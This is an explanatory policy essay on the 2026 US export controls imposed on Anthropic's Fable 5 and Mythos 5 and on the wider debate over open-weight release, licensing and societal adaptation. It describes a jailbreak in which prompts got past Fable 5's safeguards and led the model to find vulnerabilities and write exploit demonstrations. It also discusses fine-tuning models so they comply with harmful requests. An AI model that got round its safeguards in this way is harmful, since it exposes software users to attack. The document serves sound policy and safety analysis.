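One official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before turning to export controls (*Scoop*, 2026). A senior official was harsher in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking abilities through Fable 5, and that Anthropic did not take the government's request to fix the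 problem seriously. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. Lawmakers asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When they asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

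### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in their first call, officials simply asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved its deployment.

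Anthropic gave its fullest account of the bypass in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed routine defensive work but had not given access to any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

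Anthropic had also set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*, because a jailbreak may unlock some of these requests without unlocking anything dangerous. A *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much worse, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release one.

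The main conflict between the two accounts is whether the bypass gave users abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its answer, but it named the models it had compared, while the officials who told Fox Business that the full abilities were accessible produced no comparison. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass added almost no risk. The government could still reasonably have wanted a short pause to see whether a narrow jailbreak would lead to a wider one. That reason applies to Fable 5, but less easily to Mythos 5, whose partners already had a model with fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

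### Whether hosted access is an export

Anthropic's foreign customers used the models only through hosted services, so the department's power to stop them depended on treating that access as an export.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Existing regulations also let BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

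The law firm raises several difficulties. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The regulations also define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. Even the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which dealt mainly with chips, covered models' weights but not the models themselves.

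On the other hand, if Fable 5 sends a working exploit to someone in Moscow, useful information has crossed a border even though the model has not moved. Mayer Brown considers a similar, narrow reading of the letter, that BIS wanted to control dangerous outputs and not AI models in general. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the question as unsettled. The narrow reading does not easily explain why the department needed a worldwide rule, since the regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries.

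Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Members of Congress also wrote to Lutnick. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Liccardo, described the action as a significant new use of the law that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

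### Partial authorisation and withdrawal

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, because officials could name everyone who would have it.

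The government was now influencing other releases too. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting standard in the long run.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing a BIS evaluation of the risks they "now presented". The announcement did not set out conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic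 says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The company also made four commitments:

1. Government testers will get early access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, together with its safeguards.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
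4. It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. The withdrawal left the department's claim to authority intact. When one of the House committee's members asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

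### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share their models with other governments.

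The framework expressly does not restrict open-weight models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can choose whether to submit closed models for review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition, since many of the best open models are Chinese.

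Critics with different politics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created an involuntary approval system, and cites the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof. The progressive Center for American Progress reaches a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Kessler's answer to the committee supports them. A developer may decline to take part, but it knows a letter could follow. In the terms of the table above, the order provides for pre-release testing, but the threat behind it works more like a licence with unpublished conditions.

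### What a statute could require

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more formal system in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposed legislation, the leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. His rules would apply earlier than a licence to release would, because a model can do damage inside the company that trained it, or after someone steals a copy, even if it is never released. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

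The European Union's AI Act already regulates AI models, though it does not require approval before release. All developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. For models with *systemic risk*, a category based mainly on training compute, Article 55 also requires developers to test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

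A developer that publishes a model's weights and information about its design under a free licence does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for businesses, though its other duties remain. This exemption ends once the model carries systemic risk, so the developer of a very capable open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This is close to the power that Lutnick used in June, but the statute sets out when the Commission may use it.

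Even a clear legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that companies will report them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. The article suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason, and recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

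### Whether approval protects the largest companies

Companies that help write a rule may write it to suit themselves, which economists call *regulatory capture*. David Sacks used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. The August framework partly supports the charge. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the three largest closed developers saw a draft, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or who counts as a trusted partner. Companies that know the thresholds can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

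Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt small developers, because very few of them train models capable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers, and a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the big three. The threshold argument is a good answer to the charge that approval would overload small firms with paperwork, but it does little to help a firm that cannot find out where the threshold is. Officials may have reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but they could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the way to appeal.

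### Whether officials would abuse the power

Approval gives the government leverage over companies that it could use for other purposes. The James Madison Institute warns that if a developer cannot earn anything from a model until the White House clears it, an administration can demand concessions, including over what the model may output. The June directive was a bad precedent for this. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reports speculation that the directive was another way of targeting Anthropic. No published evidence establishes this, and officials gave security reasons, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the directive was a secret letter to a single company. The Cato Institute objects to the directive as a failure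 of the rule of law.

Kessler confirmed that BIS had not put the directive through the interagency review that licence applications normally receive, and said the review was unnecessary. Several lawmakers objected. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should write a lasting process into law, because one president can undo another's executive measures as easily as they were made. Anthropic likewise asked for a process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". But Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Officials would keep some discretion under any statute, since nobody can list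 every emergency in advance. But a statute could require them to give written reasons for a shutdown, which would at least have let Anthropic know what it had to fix. It could also end a shutdown after a fixed number of days unless officials renewed it, and allow a court to review the evidence in private.

American law also limits what Congress can do. Courts are very reluctant to allow a *prior restraint*, a government order that stops speech before publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restrictions on publishing open models or offering API access would be prior restraints, even though they think the Constitution's protection of speech probably does not cover model weights. A licensing law would therefore need a strong justification and probably a narrow scope.

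### Whether officials know enough, soon enough

Government testers have to keep up with companies that release a new model every few months and pay far better salaries. Events in June 2026 seem to confirm the worry that they can't. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within three days. Officials then reacted to the finding, although they and Anthropic could not agree on how serious it was.

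Part of the problem was the lack of an accepted way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. If the government and the company had shared such a scale on June 12, they could have argued about a particular score, and a third party could have repeated the test.

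Supporters of approval can also point out that public testing bodies sometimes work quickly. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it. The 30 days in the June order should be enough for tests of that kind, especially if developers lend their own staff, as Anthropic has promised to do. But no test before release will find every jailbreak, so approval works best when officials can revisit it. The government and Anthropic could revisit the approval of Fable 5 because the model had never left the company's servers.

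## The case for publishing weights under shared release norms

Supporters of open release draw a different lesson from the Fable 5 episode, in which everyone who used a general-purpose tool lost access to it because of one letter. They argue that this could not have happened if people already had copies. They want developers to publish the weights of most models, including very capable ones. Many also accept shared rules on testing and timing, provided that developers don't need an official's permission to publish.

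On July 24, 2026, about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, made this case to Washington in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. He wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty", and that the world also needs leading closed models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run one.

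### What people can do with the weights

Researchers who study how models fail often need more than an API. They may have to read a model's internal numbers while it runs, or change them to see the effect. Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Built-in filters also rule out some studies, such as a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. To find out where a model's biases come from, though, researchers also need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold.

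Publishing weights also helps protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to another company, and a bank can fine-tune a model on confidential accounts without sharing them outside the bank.

Open weights also save money. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, while anyone could download them for free. In August 2026, David Sacks praised the legal start-up Harvey for training Kimi K3 on legal data to build a specialised model, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026). Speakers of less common languages also benefit, because local developers can adapt a model that its original developer had no commercial reason to improve for them. But open models may improve more slowly after release, because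 their developers usually lack the feedback on use that a hosted service collects.

Published weights appeal to governments outside the United States and China mainly because they offer independence. The June directive barred every foreign customer from Fable 5. A Brazilian ministry running downloaded weights in its own data centre would have kept its model, whatever the US or Chinese government decided. The ministry would still depend on foreign companies for chips and for the next version.

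### The concentration-of-power argument

Supporters also object to a small group of companies or officials deciding how everyone else may use a general technology. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People increasingly depend on a few general-purpose models for work, information and computer security.
2. Someone has to decide what each model will and won't do. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone, for all its users.
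3. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies can do it, so they end up deciding for nearly everyone.
4. A government that wants to influence these decisions needs to put pressure on only those few companies.
5. Users who disagree have nowhere else to go if all the leading companies adopt similar policies or obey the same order.
6. Publishing weights gives them an alternative, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission and change how it behaves, and nobody can take the copy back.

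Kapoor and colleagues make the point about unilateral decisions by comparing AI models to social media platforms, whose rules on acceptable speech affect public life well beyond the companies that set them. The Fable 5 directive and the restricted first release of GPT-5.6 support the point about government pressure.

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, fears that AI companies and the government will reinforce each other's power. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warns against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He instead favors "permissionless innovation", with narrower measures for particular risks.

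The letter's signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which exposed a huge number of computers at once because they used similar processors. Customised open models might fail in more varied ways. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that open models can create the same problem when many applications share one base model.

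The argument is weakest in its last step. A copy of the weights is of little use without computers to run it, and the largest open models need many. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies. A developer can also stop publishing, leaving users with an ageing copy. Publication therefore lets people keep using the models they have but gives them little influence over who builds the next ones.

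Publishing weights also does little to reduce the danger from a state that trains a powerful model in secret. In its reply to the letter, Anthropic says its main worry about concentrated power is that an authoritarian government might build the strongest model and give it only to its army and security services.

### The reply that publication cannot be undone

Anything that frees users from a developer's control also frees people like the grid attacker. Anthropic raised this objection on July 27. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It also agreed with much of the letter, including the points about cost and customers' control. But it rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a biological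 weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. When it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release, a developer has reason to be careful, because it can publish weights later but can't take them back once they are published.

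The value of delaying publication depends on how reliably further study would reveal a dangerous model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model now instead of in six months would bring users $2 billion of extra benefits, but the model might be dangerous enough to cause $100 billion of harm. If six months of study would reliably reveal the danger, waiting is better whenever the chance of that harm is above 2%, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. If study would detect only half of dangerous models, waiting prevents only half of the expected harm, and the break-even chance rises to 4%. If study would reveal nothing, waiting loses the $2 billion of benefits without preventing any harm.

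Supporters of quick release can therefore dispute either the size of the danger or the value of more testing. They can also say the calculation leaves out a downside of delay. If American developers hold back while Chinese ones publish, users will build on the Chinese models, and the dangerous ability may become public anyway. Sacks made this argument the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, writing that other countries "won't play by our rules".

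### The government's advice in 2024

Two years earlier, the US government had largely sided with open release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied the question under an order from President Biden. It advised watching for risks but not restricting open weights "for currently available systems", according to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024). The agency acknowledged that its evidence offered "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

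Those future models have now arrived. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had carried out a simulated takeover of a corporate network in a government test. The politics have changed too. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although there were still no detailed safety standards for American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The NTIA's advice is therefore weak support for publishing a leading model today, though its recommendation that the government learn to monitor the risks holds up better.

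### Norms without a licensing authority

A release norm is a rule that developers follow because customers, researchers and other developers expect it, and no official has to approve the release. NVIDIA and more than 100 other organisations endorsed something similar on July 27 when they launched a security alliance. They called for openness together with strong safeguards and "rigorous evaluation", according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

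Sacks distrusts even voluntary standards. In August he called them a "Trojan horse" and warned that a self-regulating industry body could eventually make them compulsory (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). The difficulty is real, because a norm may not change anyone's behaviour unless there are penalties for breaking it, and if those penalties are serious it begins to resemble a licence.

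| Norm | Who can break it | What breaking it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests before release | A developer that skips them or chooses easy ones | Some customers' trust |
| Published risk assessment | A developer that leaves out bad results | Embarrassment, if outsiders find them |
| Staged opening | A developer in a hurry, or a tester who leaks a copy | Little for the developer; a possible lawsuit and loss of access for the leaker |
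| Waiting until closed models have been studied | A developer that wants to publish first | Little, since those who wait lose customers to it |
| Licence terms | Anyone with a copy | A lawsuit, if the developer can identify and reach them |
| Hosting-site conventions | Anyone who shares files elsewhere | A smaller audience |

Thinking Machines' tests of its Inkling models show what the norm on testing can involve. The company ran its own tests and had four outside organisations look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and signs of scheming. It also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, because an attacker could do the same. None of these tests showed a material risk beyond that of existing open models, so the company published the weights. However, in an address quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the machine-learning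 professor David Krueger said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Developers have also ignored the norm without obvious penalty. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The paper also compares Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic considered a possible weapons risk, with an open-weight DeepSeek model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but the comparison shows that one company's caution does little to stop another from publishing the weights of a capable model.

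Outsiders can check a published risk assessment more easily for an open model than for a closed one, because they can use the weights to repeat the developer's tests. But most of them can do so only after the release, when a bad result comes too late to stop it. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to list the precautions they have taken and the ones they are leaving to businesses that use the model, so that neither assumes the other is handling a given precaution.

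Staged opening gives some of those outsiders earlier access. In August 2026, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which users can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. Users would get much of the benefit of open weights, and the developer could still monitor them and revoke access. The riskiest stage is giving approved people the weights themselves. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and copies soon spread beyond the researchers it had approved.

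The norm of waiting uses closed models as a trial. Their developers can see how people misuse a new ability and report it, and a developer of open models can learn from those reports before publishing anything similar. This works only while closed models are ahead. Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking for front-end coding on its release, so for that skill there was no stronger closed model to learn from.

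Licence terms mostly restrain people who have something to lose. A listed company will usually obey a ban on military use because its lawyers will insist. Meta's licence banned military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Someone can also modify a model and upload it again without the restrictions. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope could require a risk assessment with every upload and remove models that lack one, though this would mostly stop casual users.

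A single defector can be enough to defeat any of the six norms. Suppose ten developers can build a model with a dangerous ability, and each has an independent 95% chance of following the norms. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In the other roughly 40% of cases, at least one developer publishes carelessly and anyone can get the model. Norms may still delay such a release, and they have one advantage over an American licence, because a Chinese developer can adopt them without submitting to American officials.

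### Three proposals for deciding what to release

Özcan and colleagues want a model's degree of openness to depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. Most models would stay fully open. A model above a risk threshold but useful to science would go only to verified researchers, as genetic records in some medical databases already do. Other users could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government testing institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, but Özcan and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should lie. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

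*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing a model, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A finding of "no meaningful help for attackers" means little unless the reader knows which attackers the testers had in mind, because a model might add nothing for a military laboratory but a great deal for three chemistry students. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plans before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a convenient question afterwards. The taxonomy does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to stage a release.

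Of the three proposals, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, comes closest to a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Developers consider together where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society could absorb the harm. They then place the model in a green (publish), yellow (restrict or stage the release) or red (suspend the release) zone. Developers could use the taxonomy to describe the attackers, and the verified downloads from *Beyond the Binary* as one of the yellow-zone options.

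### One model's path to release

Suppose a company wants to publish a hypothetical model called Heron and follows the framework. All the results here are invented.

The company won't be able to monitor or recall Heron after release, so under the framework it should first set a lower danger threshold than it would for a hosted service. It then considers possible attackers, from ordinary users to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. It can't rule out ordinary users for lack of skill, because a professional team could remove Heron's refusals and post the altered version for everyone.

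Heron's developer tests the model after fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. The original version refuses to attack anything, but the altered version takes over a simulated corporate network in four of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the best existing open model. In biology, the altered version does no better than other open models because the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

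Finally, the company looks at society's defences. Heron has found 300 serious flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers say fixing most of them will take three months. The company rates Heron green for biology but yellow for cyberattacks, because it is well ahead of other open models and many of its targets are still vulnerable, though it has not crossed the framework's red lines. So the company does not release the weights for now. It gives vetted defenders access on its own servers, and later opens a monitored API.

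Three months later, maintainers have fixed 240 of the flaws. Another developer has published a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts, so Heron would now add much less to what attackers can already get. The company moves Heron to the green zone and publishes its weights with a risk assessment. If the altered version had crossed a red line during this period, the company would have suspended the release.

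The process makes the company do useful work, especially testing the altered version. But the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors and gives no formula for combining them, so a company short of money could have called Heron green on the first day based on the same results.

It is also troubling that Heron looked safer in the second review partly because a rival had published a model nearly as capable. If every developer compares its model with the latest open release, open models could go from one success in ten to ten in ten through small steps, none of which looks dangerous. The framework acknowledges that small increases can add up and recommends periodic reviews of the overall trend, but it leaves those reviews to the developers.

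### China's support for openness and control

Any norm for open release needs support in China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also called for "secure and controllable" AI, with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In the same speech, he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, which analysts took as a reference to American export controls.

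In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are scarce. This complicates the argument from national independence, because a country that downloads Kimi K3 can keep it but may still come to rely on Chinese developers for updates and expertise.

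It is less clear what Xi means by control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She adds that Xi also spoke of losing control of AI itself, apparently for the first time in public. Whichever he means, Beijing can no more recall published weights than anyone else can, so it has to exercise most of its control before release. Schaefer therefore expects more testing of capabilities and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

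Chinese companies may also become less open for their own reasons. Leading models cost more to train each year, and companies can recover that money more easily by selling access to closed models. Arcesati mentions media reports that access to Chinese open models might be restricted, and in October Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

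## The case for preparing society for wide access

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, models as capable as today's would keep getting cheaper to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with GPT-3. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model of that level would have to supervise all of these organisations, and perhaps one day private individuals.

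People who find this persuasive conclude that restriction only gains time, and that governments and companies should use that time to make misuse less harmful. Bernardi and colleagues call this *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm expected from an ability while taking as given that it exists and who has it. Unlike refusals, filters and licences, which change the model or who can use it, adaptation changes the world around them. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate while also cutting emissions. They also cite British road safety, where speed limits and public campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without taking cars away from drivers.

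Adaptation also avoids restricting honest users. Removing knowledge of virology from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and doctors. A country that can quickly detect and contain an outbreak has less need to remove that knowledge.

The idea has gained support as misuse has grown. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made societal resilience a fourth pillar of their research agenda, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control. They did so because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

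### Why dangerous abilities are hard to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepted that AI might make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and that somebody would try. She rejected the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent models with these capabilities from spreading, as they try to do with nuclear weapons.

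Her argument depends on a distinction between two things a policy might try to control. A *frontier target* is the most advanced model at any given time. Training one takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government can find the few organisations able to do it. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to black out a power grid. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, until a model that has it can run on a good gaming computer. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

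The grid attacker needs only a model good enough for that grid, so preventing the attack means controlling access to a fixed level of capability. Defenders might still stay ahead by using newer models than attackers have. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports a similar policy for a different reason. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can ever be the main defence against misuse, because a harmful request often looks harmless without its context. A model asked to write a persuasive email to a company's employee has no way to distinguish a fraud from a sales campaign. But the employer's mail filter can detect a suspicious pattern, and the browser can block a fake login page. Narayanan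 and Kapoor therefore want most of the effort to go into defences like these.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI ability to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three, with a different kind of measure for each. *Avoidance* makes harmful use less likely, either by denying attackers something else they need or by threatening credible punishment. *Defence* stops an attempt from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does.

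In the grid case, the use is the attack on the operator's network, the initial harm is the blackout, and the impact is what the region suffers without power. Agreements that make it easier to prosecute foreign hackers may deter the attacker. If they don't, the attack may still fail because the operator has fixed the flaw in its controllers. If the power goes out anyway, hospitals with generators can keep working, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner.

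Suppose a small group uses a model to help it make a known virus, and orders the DNA from a DNA synthesis company. The company can screen the order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If the group gets the DNA elsewhere and releases the virus, masks and clean indoor air may keep it from infecting many people at first. Contact tracing, quarantine and vaccines can then limit the outbreak.

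| Threat and link | Measure | Who pays | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, avoid | Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders | Governments | Years |
| Grid, defend | Patches for the controllers | The manufacturer, then the operator and its customers | Weeks to write, months or longer to install |
| Grid, remedy | Hospital generators and restart drills | Hospitals, operators and governments | Months for drills, longer for new generators |
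| Virus, avoid | Screening of DNA orders | DNA companies and their customers | Months for one company, years to cover all of them |
| Virus, defend | Masks and air filters | Governments and building owners | Months for masks, years for buildings |
| Virus, remedy | A new vaccine | Mostly governments | About a year at best, then another for rollout |

The times are rough estimates. The last one comes from Covid-19, for which companies developed vaccines unusually fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. It took until late 2021 for half the world's people to get a first dose.

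Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies with robust screening. A privately funded group could still look for a company that doesn't screen.

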